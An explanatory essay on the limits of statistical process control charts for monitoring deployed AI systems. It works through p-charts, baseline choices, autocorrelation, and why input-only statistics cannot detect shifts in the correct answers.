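# Why process-control assumptions fail for AI systems whose inputs and operating environment change

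## What statistical process control assumes

Statistical process control (SPC) is a set of methods for judging, from data collected over time, whether a process is behaving as it did before. Manufacturers of telephone equipment developed it in the 1920s, and hospitals and offices later adopted it. Its central tool is the control chart, which plots a statistic, such as the weekly share of defective items, against limits computed from past data. A point outside the limits is a reason to investigate. People who run artificial intelligence (AI) systems now want to use the same charts to monitor error rates after release. However, limits computed from past data support a prediction only while the same causes affect the process, and many of those causes change in a deployed AI system.

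Statistical process control came out of the Bell telephone system. Around 1920, Bell's manufacturing arm, the Western Electric Company, learned from experience that repeatedly adjusting a process to correct its departures from the average could make the output more variable, according to MacTutor's biography of the physicist Walter Shewhart. For example, suppose a machine's random errors e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on are independent, each with variance σ². If the operator leaves the machine alone, the output has variance σ². If the operator instead measures each piece and shifts the setting by the opposite of its deviation from the target, each new piece deviates by its own error minus the previous one, eₜ − eₜ₋₁, and the variance doubles to 2σ².

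So the company needed a rule for when to intervene and when to leave the machine alone. Shewhart sketched one in a memorandum dated May 16, 1924. *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes his sketch as the first modern control chart.

The rule depends on a distinction between two sources of variation. *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (Shewhart, 1931) introduced it with the example of a person writing the letter *a* repeatedly and trying to make every copy alike. The copies still differ because the paper is not smooth, the pencil lead is not uniform, and many other small influences act that nobody could list. Yet one person's letters vary within a range, and that range differs from another person's. A stable process always shows this kind of variation, called common-cause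 variation (Shewhart wrote of "chance causes"). Special-cause variation comes from something that was not acting when the control limits were set, such as a broken pencil point. Shewhart called this an "assignable" cause, meaning one that an investigator can find and remove. The limits on a control chart are a practical way to tell the two kinds of variation apart.

Quality engineers use a control chart in two phases. In Phase I, they gather past data, compute provisional limits, investigate the points outside them, discard those that had a special cause, and recompute the limits. The remaining data are the baseline. In Phase II, they plot new results as they arrive and compare each with the baseline limits. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, add a planning phase before these two and a maintenance phase after them, because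 processes change and the old limits then no longer describe the variation engineers should expect.

### The p-chart

For an AI system whose answers are either right or wrong, the natural chart is the p-chart, which tracks a proportion. Let p be the baseline error rate and n the number of cases that reviewers score each week. If every case has the same probability p of being an error, and the cases are independent, the number of errors in a week follows a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1−p). Dividing by n gives the weekly error rate a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). The chart's centre line is p, and its limits lie three standard deviations to either side:

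p ± 3√(p(1−p)/n)

If a system has a baseline error rate of 5% and reviewers score 400 cases a week, the standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 1.09 percentage points, so the limits are roughly 1.7% and 8.3%. An ordinary week has about 20 errors, and a week is outside the limits if it has 34 or more, or 6 or fewer. Unusually low counts should also be investigated, because they are often a sign that something has gone wrong with the scoring.

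Setting control limits at three standard deviations is a convention. Zwetsloot and her co-authors note that Shewhart justified it with Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at most about 11% of results from a stable process fall outside such limits, whatever the shape of their distribution. For a normal distribution, 0.27% do. In the 5% example, a little over 0.2% of weeks fall outside the limits, or about one false alarm every eight years. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* calls the usual risk level arbitrary and leaves the choice to whoever bears the cost of a needless search.

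Limits wide enough to keep false alarms rare also slow detection. If the true error rate in the example rises from 5% to 7%, the chance of 34 or more errors in a given week is about 14%, and the operator waits seven weeks on average for a point outside the limits. If the rate doubles to 10%, the chance of detection in the first week is about 86%. To detect small lasting changes, engineers use charts that combine evidence across weeks. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up deviations from the target, and the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart averages past results, giving the most recent the most weight. Engineers also look for patterns inside the limits. NIST gives an example of 30 points in which the first 25 lie above the centre line and the last five below it.

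Whether a defect rate falls outside its control limits depends on the sample size as well as the rate. Shewhart compared a year of inspections for two kinds of telephone apparatus, both with about 1% defective on average. In May, 15 of 498 items of the first kind were defective, and in February, 3 of 99 items of the second kind were defective. Both rates are 3.0%, but only the May result lies outside its limits. Inspectors checked about 480 items a month of the first kind and only about 150 of the second, and the limits are wider for the second kind because defect rates vary more in smaller samples.

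The formula assumes that the same p applies to every case and that errors are independent, so one error does not make the next more likely. The calculation also assumes that reviewers apply the same standard every week. If they become stricter, the plotted rate rises even though the system's answers are no worse.

### What "stable" means

Engineers call a process stable, or "in statistical control", when all its variation comes from a constant set of causes. In 1931, Shewhart defined a phenomenon as controlled if past experience allows us to "predict, at least within limits," its future variation. He meant that an engineer can state, at least approximately, the probability that the next result will fall in a certain range.

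Some uncertain outcomes are not predictable in this sense. Shewhart asked his readers to compare two bets about a day thirty years in the future, one on the price of a favourite stock and one on the share of heads in a hundred tosses of a penny. Chance affects both, but only the tosses have what he called a constant system of chance causes, in which the probability of each result does not change over time. Past tosses can therefore help predict future ones, but even thirty years of share prices may be of little use in predicting later prices.

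In the foreword to Shewhart's *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control* (1939), the statistician W. Edwards Deming, who edited the book, argued that until an experiment reaches a state of control, there is no fixed population for the data to represent, and the statistician's calculations alone are "an illusion if not a delusion". Whether SPC must assume stability or can test for it is disputed, but on either view, control limits calculated from last year's data apply next week only if the same causes of variation are still present.

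Shewhart did not think theory could settle whether real processes ever reach that state, so he offered evidence from the factory. For about thirty items that Bell used by the million, engineers traced the causes of monthly defect rates outside their limits. Between 1923–24 and late 1926, the proportion of results in control rose from 68% to 84%, and the average share of defective items fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. There was no comparison group, so some of that gain may have had other causes.

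In a second case, researchers measured the electrical resistance of a new insulating material 204 times and plotted the averages of groups of four. Several averages fell outside the limits. The researchers found and removed several causes, and in a new series every average fell inside. The material was important, so they kept searching, but they found no more causes. This extra search makes the case more telling than the first. The limits had separated removable causes from the rest, in a setting where the researchers could keep the material and test conditions constant after the search.

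### Stable, good and within specification

NIST's handbook chapter warns that "in control" means only that a process is predictable in a statistical sense. An AI system that gets 30% of its cases wrong, week after week, is stable. With 400 cases a week, its control limits run from about 23% to 37%, and its error rate can stay inside them for years. Stability is still useful, because engineers who change the system can then tell whether the change made a difference.

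Being in statistical control is different from meeting a specification. Control limits are calculated from the process's past performance, whereas specification limits are set by what somebody requires of it. Suppose a contract allows at most 6% errors in each week's sample. A system that is perfectly stable at 5% will break the contract by chance in about 15% of weeks, nearly always with its points inside the control limits. A system can also meet the contract while out of control. If its error rate jumps from 1% to 3%, it is still comfortably within the contract but above the upper control limit, which is about 2.5% for a 1% baseline.

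Engineers therefore compare a process with its specification in a second step, called capability analysis. ASTM, the standards organisation, defines capability in terms of how a process behaves once it is in statistical control. For a measurement such as the width of a part, the simplest index, Cp, is the distance between the specification limits divided by six standard deviations of the process. A Cp of 1 corresponds to 0.27% rejects if the measurements are normally distributed and centred between the limits. If the centre and spread may change from month to month, the index describes only the month the data came from.

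### A deployed AI system as a process

SPC appeals to people who run AI systems because they have to decide whether a bad week reflects a real change or ordinary variation. The same input can produce different outputs, and error rates vary from week to week. NIST considers monitoring after deployment crucial partly because AI systems vary in unpredictable ways. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on practitioner workshops and a literature review, quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor. SPC is an established method that needs only a modest scored sample and no access to the inside of the model, and it discourages the sort of over-correction that troubled Western Electric.

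*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) presents Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts as tools for monitoring medical AI. It takes the Shewhart chart's mean and standard deviation from the period before deployment, so the chart's baseline for normal behavior comes from a time when no one yet relied on the system.

Such a chart works only if some parts of the process stay constant. For example, an online shop might use a system to answer customers' questions and have reviewers score 400 of its answers a week. Five parts of this process can change.

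- The inputs. The shop starts selling abroad, and more customers ask about customs duties.
- The correct answers. The shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, and "Can I send this back after three weeks?" now has a different right answer.
- The model and its harness, which is the software around the model, such as its standing instructions, default settings, memory and tools. A supplier replaces the model, or an employee edits the instructions.
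- The users. Customers learn which phrasings get a refund, or stop checking what the system tells them.
- The measure itself. The shop gives its reviewers new guidelines, or replaces them with a second AI model that grades the first.

Machine-learning researchers call a change in either of the first two parts a distribution shift, meaning any change over time in the joint distribution of the input X and the correct output Y. In an input shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the correct output for each input stays the same, as with the customs questions. In a relationship shift, the correct output for a given input, P(Y|X), changes, as with the new returns period.

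All five parts feed into the one number on the chart, or should. Write Pₜ(x) for the share of week t's cases that have input x, and eₜ(x) for the probability that the reviewers mark the system's answer to x as wrong. The expected error rate in week t is then

pₜ = Σₓ Pₜ(x) · eₜ(x)

The users and the mix of inputs they send determine Pₜ(x). The correct answers, the model with its harness, and the reviewers' standard all affect eₜ(x). A p-chart with a fixed baseline treats pₜ as a constant p. A factory's raw material, drawings, machines and gauges correspond to most of these terms, but its engineers can buy steel to a set grade and recalibrate a gauge against a reference. The shop, by contrast, cannot keep its customers' questions the same from year to year. The sum also leaves out what customers do with an answer, such as throwing away a receipt after reading that they would not need it.

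## Does process control presuppose stability or test for it?

A control chart might reveal a moving error rate in time, so the movement alone does not make the chart useless. The case against relying on control charts for deployed AI needs three premises.

1. Limits computed from past data are a guide to action only if the causes behind those data are still at work.
2. In a deployed AI system those causes do not persist, because the inputs, the correct answers, the model and the users all change.
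3. The resulting departures do not reliably appear in the measure on the chart.

If all three hold, a quiet chart (one with no points outside its limits) is weak evidence that the system still works. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely a quiet chart is when the system works than when it is failing. If a chart would stay quiet 90% of the time for a working system and 80% of the time for a failing one, a quiet chart multiplies the odds that the system works by only 90/80, or 1.125.

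The claims about change and visibility are empirical, and whether they hold depends on the system. The claim about past data concerns inference, and quality engineers have argued over it for decades.

### Describing a batch and predicting a process

The clearest support for it comes from Deming (1975), *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, which divides statistical studies by what people will do with the result. In an enumerative study, people will act on the material they sampled, as when a buyer assays samples from a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it. In an analytic study, they will act on the process that produced the material, to get better results later. Trials of wheat varieties, drugs and manufacturing methods are analytic. In a wheat trial, for example, the seed tested will not be planted again, so the result is used to choose what to plant in later years.

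To tell the two apart, Deming suggested imagining that every unit had been examined. A complete assay of the ore would establish what the shipload is worth, apart from errors in the assay, but a complete inspection of last week's product would not show what the process will do next week.

Larger samples can reduce the error of an enumerative study as far as the budget allows. Deming held that in an analytic study "it is impossible to compute the risk of making a wrong decision". The result depends on conditions such as the place, the dates, the patients and the range of voltages, and those exact conditions will not recur. No statistical method can extend the results of a drug trial to a longer period of use than the trial covered. When an airline wrote to Deming that nine new aircraft would have completed 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service, he asked how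 past tests could cover all future conditions.

An AI system's score on a test set is an enumerative result, meaning that it describes a fixed collection of cases. If the system makes 100 errors on 2,000 cases, its error rate is 5%, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 4% to 6%. The interval allows for chance in which 2,000 cases were drawn from the source. With 20,000 cases it would narrow to about 0.3 percentage points either side, but it would still not account for any differences between that source and next March's customers. A developer who tells users to expect 5% errors is using a description of a fixed collection to predict how a process will behave.

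The same gap remains even if the online shop scores every answer its system gave last month. This 100% sample would give the exact value of Σₓ Pₜ(x) · eₜ(x) for last month, but next month has its own mix of questions and its own probabilities of error.

People do make such predictions, often sensibly. Deming worked with a railway that hauled iron-ore pellets, where two years of tests showed little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of pellets per car. The engineers and accountants used the finding because they were confident that the correlation would be much the same the next year. Deming credited their knowledge of the railway, since statistical theory could not have predicted that the correlation would hold. So the claim about past data is only that a forecast needs a reason, from outside the data, to think that the causes will persist.

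Deming did not direct any of this against control charts, which his followers regard as the proper tool for analytic problems. Hunter's *Enumerative and Analytic Studies* quotes an article by Lloyd Provost that recommends graphs of repeated samples because the population keeps shifting. Provost gives a Shewhart chart of infection rates in an intensive care unit as an example. On that reading, a changing process is a reason to draw a control chart.

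### Stability as an achievement

Neave and Wheeler (1996), in *Shewhart’s Charts and The Probability Approach*, state this objection forcefully. They argue that academic statisticians got the logic of the control chart backwards by assuming a stable process with a known distribution, deriving limits from it, and then telling users that their data must be normal and independent before they could draw a chart. Neave and Wheeler regard these conditions as mathematical conveniences that came to be treated as requirements. Before anyone assumes stability, Shewhart's chart tests whether the data look as though one constant system of causes produced them, so that the past can help predict the future. Both possible results are equally useful.

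Those who raise this objection agree that past data guide action only while the same causes persist, but they add that a control chart is how one finds out whether they have. Using a chart doesn't require the process to be perfectly stable either. Neave and Wheeler quote Deming's view that no process is "steady, unwavering" except in artificial demonstrations, so nobody can calculate the probability that a signal is false. Limits at three standard deviations are justified instead by long experience that points outside them lead people to causes worth finding.

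The historical record favours this reading. Shewhart wrote in 1939 that states of statistical control are rare in nature and people usually have to bring them about, as researchers did with the insulating material. He expected the work to begin with an unstable process.

Two later works that seem to count against control charts are also consistent with the objection. Alwan and Roberts (1995), in *The Problem of Misplaced Control Limits*, examined 235 quality-control applications and found that they usually violated the charts' assumptions, so the limits may often be in the wrong place. But the count of violations doesn't show how many of those charts led to a wrong decision. Box (1989), in *Must We Randomize Our Experiment?*, goes further and calls stationarity, in which a process behaves the same way over time, a purely conceptual idea. Machine parts wear, operators forget their instructions,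 and crews fail to pass things on. If that is true of every factory, and factories have still benefited from control charts for a century, then instability alone cannot rule out using the charts for AI.

Box treats all models as approximations and asks whether stationarity is a good enough one for the job. He suggests testing one's own beliefs about a process by imagining two measurements taken some number of steps apart and asking whether the typical difference between them grows as the gap grows. If it does, the process is not stationary.

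A standard model shows how much this can matter. *Statistical Control by Monitoring and Adjustment*, a 1996 book by Box and Alberto Luceño, gives a central place to the integrated moving average process, as *Process Management in a Non-Stationary World* (2013) explains. In this model each change from one value to the next is

zₜ₊₁ − zₜ = aₜ₊₁ − θaₜ

where the a's are independent random shocks with variance σ², and θ sets how much of each shock dies away. Adding up m such changes gives a difference with variance σ²[1 + θ² + (m − 1)(1 − θ)²]. If θ is 1, the variance is 2σ² at any distance, and the process is stationary. If θ is 0.5, it is 1.25σ² for neighbouring values and 26σ² for values 100 steps apart, so the typical difference is about 4.6 times as large. An approximation that serves for a month can therefore be useless over two years, even though nothing dramatic happens in between.

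### What detection needs

A chart can detect instability only by comparing measurements with a reference. Shewhart insisted that a run of points inside the limits does not show that a process is in control, because special causes come and go and may be absent while the data are collected. He had never found a conclusion of control that held up in later work when it was based on a small sample alone. His rule of thumb was at least 25 samples of four measurements each, all taken under what seemed to be the same conditions, and perhaps 1,000 measurements in total if an engineer wanted to set the tightest economical tolerances.

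The shop plots one point a week, so 25 points take nearly six months. Throughout that time it would have to keep the same model, instructions, mix of questions and reviewers. It could plot daily samples instead and have 25 points within a month. The shorter period is more likely to be stable, but it covers only one month's conditions, so limits set in August may be wrong for December.

Shewhart reported that control, once reached, "usually continues". His example was a chart of the blowing times of a type of fuse. The averages of 136 successive samples stayed within the limits almost as well as random draws would have, but this was a manufacturing process from which engineers had already removed the special causes. Box, who thought any process drifts if left to itself, attributed such steadiness to extraordinary precautions: checking, recalibration and sometimes intervention. An operator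 who buys a model from a supplier and takes questions from the public can take few of these precautions.

Neave and Wheeler see the chart mainly as a help in getting a process into a satisfactory state, and they call monitoring a minor part of what it can do. But people who run AI systems want it for monitoring, and for that someone has to know that the baseline period was stable. Otherwise the limits have no clear meaning. Zwetsloot and colleagues also require stability, since they fit a model only to clean data from a stable process, and they add that processes are typically unstable, in unpredictable ways, when this work begins. Engineers therefore use a chart to test for stability while they are still working on a process, and presuppose stability once they have set the limits and started monitoring.

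The other half of the reply concerns what happens after an alarm. *The SHEWHART Procedure*, a manual page from the statistical software company SAS, contrasts two traditions. Statistical process control assumes that a process stays on target unless an unexpected but removable cause arises. Engineering process control, which continuously adjusts a process, assumes that known causes nobody can eliminate are always moving it.

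Many changes around an AI system are closer to the engineering assumption. Suppose an alarm prompts the shop to investigate, and within an afternoon it finds that a third of the new errors concern customs duties. The shop could remove the cause only by turning away customers from abroad, which it doesn't want to do. It can add customs rules to the system's instructions, which may well lower the error rate, but it then has a different process and no baseline for it. In a factory, an engineer who replaces a worn tool gets the old process back, and the old limits apply again.

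Some AI faults, like a worn tool, can be fixed once they are found. If an employee makes a bad edit to the instructions, a colleague can undo it, and a chart that helped them find the edit has done what Shewhart designed it for. The objection therefore holds for changes that the operator can reverse. It is much weaker for changes in what customers ask, in what the right answer is, or in a supplier's model when the operator can no longer get the earlier version.

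### When one week resembles the last

Slow changes also disturb the control limits. Error rates in neighbouring weeks are often alike because a sale, a delivery problem or a wave of similar complaints lasts several weeks. Statisticians call this autocorrelation and measure it by the correlation ρ between one value and the next. It most affects the individuals chart, which plots single values and takes its limits from the differences between neighbouring values. Zwetsloot et al. write that Neave's co-author Donald Wheeler recommends this chart for proportions as well, so it is a natural choice for weekly error rates.

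If the values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average absolute difference between neighbours, called the average moving range, is 1.128σ. The engineer divides by 1.128 to estimate σ and sets the limits three of these estimates from the mean. If neighbouring values have autocorrelation ρ, however, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the estimate is about σ√(1 − ρ), which is half of σ when ρ = 0.75. The limits then lie only 1.5 true standard deviations from the mean, and the share of points outside them rises from 0.27% to 13.4%. The shop could expect about seven alarms a year instead of one every seven years. SAS's *Autocorrelation in Process Data* illustrates the same effect with 100 readings from a chemical process, where the ordinary limits seem too tight and give too many false signals.

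Whether the signals are false is disputed. SAS notes Wheeler's argument that autocorrelation does not seriously distort the limits until it reaches about 0.80. By the calculation above, 18% of points would fall outside the limits at that level. Neave and Wheeler would reject the percentage because it assumes a fixed distribution, which real processes lack. In a 2010 reply to a reader at Quality Digest, Wheeler treated autocorrelation as a sign that a process is changing, which would make the extra alarms correct. That is a fair answer for an engineer who can find and stop whatever is making the process wander. The shop, however, would investigate seven times a year and find each time only that customers' problems come in waves.

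Statisticians commonly reduce false alarms on such a chart by computing the limits from the overall standard deviation of the baseline data. This restores the 0.27% false-alarm rate if the process wanders around a fixed mean and the baseline is long enough to show its full range. If the process has no fixed mean, as in the integrated moving average model with θ below 1, the overall standard deviation depends on how long one collects data, so there is no right value to use.

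The other remedy is to forecast each value from earlier ones and plot the forecast errors. In the chemical example, the errors stay within their limits, and SAS concludes that the process is in control. But forecasts also adapt when a process gets worse, which makes the change harder to detect. In the simplest model, each forecast deviates from the mean by ρ times the previous value's deviation. If the error rate rises permanently, the first week's forecast error includes the whole rise. With ρ = 0.75, later forecasts include three quarters of the rise, so their errors include only a quarter. If the first week doesn't trigger an alarm, each later week has a smaller chance of doing so.

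### A fixed or a rolling baseline

When a process keeps changing, its operator has to decide which past period to compare it with. Suppose the error rate on the p-chart with 400 scored cases a week has been steady at 5% and then rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, reaching 10% in week 50. Assume that the reviewers score every case correctly.

With the baseline fixed at 5%, the chart signals an alarm at 34 errors. At least one alarm is more likely than not by week 19, when the true error rate is 6.9%. From week 35 on, more than half of all weeks are outside the limits, and by week 70 about 99% are. The chart therefore detects the decline reasonably early. But if the errors come from harder questions that the shop cannot turn away, the alarm becomes permanent and the chart no longer helps anyone notice other problems. A faulty update in week 70 that added three more percentage points of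 error would not change the weekly signal.

A rolling baseline, with limits recomputed each week from the previous 12 weeks, can still miss a steady rise. When a rate climbs steadily, the average of the last w weeks trails the current rate by (w + 1)/2 weeks. With w = 12, the lag is 6.5 weeks, or 0.65 percentage points. The limits also widen as the rate rises. In week 50 the centre line is near 9.35% and the upper limit near 13.7%, so a true rate of 10% is well within the limits.

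| | Fixed baseline of 5% | Rolling 12-week baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit in week 50 | 8.3% | about 13.7% |
| Chance of an alarm in week 50 | about 86% | a little over 1% |
| Chance of no alarm in the first 52 weeks | practically nil | close to one half |

The chance of a rolling-baseline alarm never rises much above 2% in any week. Even allowing for sampling error in the 12-week average, the shop has close to an even chance of seeing no alarm in a year when its error rate doubles. Any alarm will probably be a single point between ordinary weeks, much like a false alarm. Roughly two points in three lie above the moving centre line, so a rule about long runs on one side of the line would improve the odds of detecting the increase.

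A longer window makes slow declines easier to detect. With 52 weeks of data, the centre line trails by 2.65 points, and by the end of the first year the chance of an alarm is about one in five each week. But after a change the shop has examined and accepted, such as its expansion abroad, the chart takes a year to catch up. Short windows adapt too quickly. A 12-week baseline would probably catch a sudden jump from 5% to 10% in its first week, but three months later the centre line would be at 10% and the alarms would have stopped, even if nobody had fixed the problem.

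This is why a column in Quality Digest advises never letting software recalculate control limits automatically, since the chart may then miss important changes. Zwetsloot and her co-authors favour regularly checking whether the original model still fits recent data. They would revise the limits if it does not and the process appears stable, but leave them alone if the difference is too small to matter in practice. One trigger they suggest is a rise in false alarms, but someone must first establish that the alarms are false, which takes the kind of process knowledge that Deming's railway engineers had.

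Human review can also let a slow decline through. If the shop's manager looks at the chart every 12 weeks, the true error rate at successive reviews is 5%, 6.2%, 7.4%, 8.6% and 9.8%. Each rise from the previous quarter is small and has a plausible explanation. A manager who approves every revision to the baseline is in effect using a rolling baseline. Keeping the launch baseline on the same page guards against this, and so does a fixed requirement such as the contract's 6%, which does not depend on past performance. An operator can run both charts, using the fixed one to measure the distance from launch and the rolling one to catch abrupt changes, but neither shows whether a gradual change is acceptable.

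A year without alarms is also much stronger evidence of a steady error rate on the fixed chart than on the rolling chart. The rolling chart has about a 79% chance of a year without alarms when the error rate is steady, and nearly a 50% chance when errors double. Such a year therefore multiplies the odds that the rate stayed steady rather than doubled by about 1.6, so someone who thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of a steady rate at a little over 60%. On the fixed chart, a year without alarms almost rules out such a rise in the error rate that reviewers record. It doesn't rule out a rise in errors that reviewers fail to recognise, such as a confident wrong answer about the returns period that they mark as correct.

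## When inputs change and when the right answers change

Even when reviewers recognise every error, the weekly error rate combines two quantities that can change separately. For a fixed model, the sum that gave the shop's expected error rate becomes

R = Σₓ P(x) · P(error | x)

An input shift changes the mix of cases, P(x), while a relationship shift changes the right answer for a given case. Because the system keeps giving its old answer, its chance of error on that case, P(error | x), changes too.

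An operator can chart the inputs as soon as they arrive, such as the share of questions about customs duties or the average age of a hospital's patients. This chart covers only P(x). A chart of errors reflects changes in both factors, but it requires labels, which are the correct answers or later outcomes used to score the outputs. Labels may take minutes or months to arrive. The error chart also plots only the total error, so it cannot show which factor changed.

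### One total, two causes

Suppose a system handles routine and complex cases. Routine cases make up 80% of the total, and the system gets 2% of them wrong. It gets 12% of the complex cases wrong, so its overall error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%. Each week the operator samples 400 cases and plots the results on two p-charts. One tracks the share of complex cases, with limits of 14% and 26%, and the other tracks the error rate, with limits of about 1.1% and 6.9%.

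| | Routine / complex share | Error rate, routine / complex | Overall error rate | Input chart | Error chart, once labels arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 / 20 | 2% / 12% | 4% | quiet | quiet |
| Easier mix | 95 / 5 | 2% / 12% | 2.5% | alarm | about a 3% chance of an alarm each week |
| Right answers change | 80 / 20 | 7% / 12% | 8% | quiet | about a 79% chance |
| Harder mix | 40 / 60 | 2% / 12% | 8% | alarm | about a 79% chance |
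| Both at once | 95 / 5 | 3.6% / 12% | 4% | alarm | quiet |

When the mix of cases becomes easier, the input chart gives an alarm even though the system is making fewer mistakes. When the right answers to routine cases change, errors double but the input chart gives no alarm. The error chart will probably detect the doubling in the first week for which it has labels, but if labels take 90 days to arrive, the system will have handled about 5,000 more cases by then.

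The error chart looks the same whether the right answers have changed or the mix of cases has become harder. If the answers have changed, someone has to correct the system. If the mix is harder, the system still performs as well as before on each kind of case, and the operator might send more of the complex ones to a person. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on models that rank company shares, cites a formal version of this problem by Hinder and colleagues. They showed in 2023 that no method based on a model's losses alone can detect every change in the relationship between inputs and right answers, and that such methods can be systematically wrong about when one has happened.

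In the last row the two changes cancel out. The error rate on routine cases has risen by about 80%, but the mix has become easier, so the total is still 4%. Separate error charts for routine and complex cases would show the rise, if someone had recorded each case's type. Splitting the sample also makes the limits wider. With only 20 complex cases a week, the upper limit for that group is about 34%, so its error rate could double to 24% and the weekly results would usually stay below the limit.

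The size of an input shift is a poor guide to its harm. Moving 15 percentage points of cases from complex to routine lowers the overall error rate to 2.5%, and moving 15 points the other way raises it to 5.5%. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Trust a PFN* that, in general, the change in accuracy depends only on how much weight a shift moves into or out of the cases the model gets wrong. In one of their datasets, a model predicts whether people have high incomes, and the new batch consists of women, who in that data have high incomes less often. Accuracy does not fall, because "low income" is now right more often.

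They also tested a detector that looks for harmful changes in unlabelled data. On seven datasets where the population had changed without harming accuracy, it raised a false alarm half the time on average. A hospital that investigated every alarm would waste much of its effort.

An operator who knows the baseline error rate for each group can use an input chart to forecast the new overall error rate. The operator multiplies each group's new share by its old error rate and adds the results, which gives 2.5% for the easier mix. Statisticians call this importance weighting, and it needs no new labels. But the forecast is right only if the error rate within each group has stayed the same, which cannot be confirmed without new labels.

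### What unlabelled data cannot show

No statistic computed only from the inputs or the model's own outputs can reliably detect a relationship shift. Suppose the online shop shortens its returns period, and customers, who have not heard, keep asking the same questions. The system gives the same answers with the same confidence, so any statistic computed from the questions, answers or confidence scores has the same distribution as before. A test with a 1% chance of a false alarm therefore has only a 1% chance of detecting this change, however many cases it uses. The loss of accuracy depends on how many customers ask about returns, and can range from none to almost total.

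*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that an operator cannot work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new inputs unless some assumption about the shift determines the new P(Y|X). This holds even if the operator knows the full baseline distribution of inputs and correct answers, and the exact distribution of the new inputs. Without such an assumption, the correct answers could have changed in any way, and no test on unlabelled data can put an upper limit on the loss. Every method of estimating accuracy without labels therefore depends on an assumption about the shift, whether or not its designers state it.

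Knowing that the shift is one of two common types is not enough either. In an example simplified from Garg and colleagues, a clinic's model predicts an infection whenever a patient has a fever. At first, 20% of patients are infected, and fever occurs in 90% of the infected and 10% of the rest. So 26% of patients have a fever, and the model is wrong about 10% of patients. Later, the share with a fever rises to 50%.

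- If a patient with a fever is as likely to be infected as before, the shift is purely in the inputs, and the model is now wrong about 16.7% of patients.
- If the infection itself has spread, and infected and uninfected patients each have fevers as often as before, then half of all patients are infected and the model is still wrong about 10%. Statisticians call this a label shift, since the mix of correct answers has changed.

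The fever chart is identical in the two cases, so a method that gives the right error rate for one will be wrong for the other.

Faults in data pipelines create the same ambiguity. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, or because a failed database join replaces their activity with zeros. Subscribers who listen less are more likely to leave, but a failed join doesn't make anyone more likely to leave, so zero recorded activity becomes a less reliable sign that a subscriber will go.

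The researchers simulated both changes and used importance weighting to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of leavers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. When behaviour had changed, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average. When the join had failed for half the records, it was off by 0.16, more than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had changed. An operator who trusted the estimate might have retrained a sound model instead of repairing the database.

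To test what happens when only the correct answers change, Nguyen and colleagues swapped the correct answers among the classes in ten datasets and left the inputs untouched. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector's score for telling changed batches from ordinary ones stayed within 0.03 of its no-change value on nine of the ten datasets. On the tenth, the way they sampled the cases slightly altered the inputs, and the detector picked that up. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a similar test in two domains, in which no indicator changed.

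The results of these experiments were almost inevitable, since the detectors received the same data before and after. The experiments do not show how often a real relationship shift leaves the inputs unchanged, which matters more to anyone deciding whether to rely on an input chart. Many real changes affect both the inputs and their relationship to the right answers. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) treats such mixed shifts as a separate category and counts them as detectable without labels. At the shop, customers would eventually hear about the shorter returns period and complain, and the change in their questions might set off an alarm.

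Estimates without labels can also be good in practice. Garg and colleagues proposed a method that counts how many new cases exceed a confidence threshold chosen on labelled baseline data. Across image and language benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts. Operators can reasonably use such an estimate when they have reason to think the relationship between inputs and right answers has held, but that reason has to come from knowledge of the process, as it did for Deming's railway engineers.

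### Feng and colleagues' case for control charts

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, argue that hospitals can deal with much of this by using several charts, assigned to the different kinds of shift. Hospitals already use SPC to monitor surgery and infection rates, and Feng and colleagues want them to set up dedicated units to do the same for AI. They define common-cause variation as the error a model makes because patients vary unpredictably, and special-cause variation as an unexpected fall in performance caused by a distribution shift.

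| What may change | Charts that Feng and colleagues assign | Needs outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| How often the outcome occurs, P(Y) | Shewhart, CUSUM or EWMA | yes |
| A single input | CUSUM or EWMA | no |
| How several inputs vary together | multivariate CUSUM or EWMA, Hotelling's T² | no |
| Overall performance | CUSUM or EWMA on the average error | yes |
| The relationship P(Y\|X) | generalised likelihood ratio test, fluctuation tests | yes |

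Hotelling's T² measures how far a case lies from the baseline average, allowing for how the inputs normally vary together. A heart rate of 110 and a temperature of 36.5 °C might each be common but rarely occur in the same patient. The generalised likelihood ratio test refits the model to the data since each date on which the relationship between inputs and outcomes might have changed, and compares each refitted model with the original. Fluctuation tests check for a lasting change in the model's residuals, which are the differences between its predictions and the outcomes.

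The likelihood ratio test compares two models of the outcome given the inputs, so it is designed to detect changes in P(Y|X), not changes in the mix of patients. It therefore partly separates the two factors, though it needs outcomes and assumes that the model has the right form. It also cannot be applied directly to a neural network, so Feng and colleagues suggest applying it to a simple formula that converts the network's scores into probabilities.

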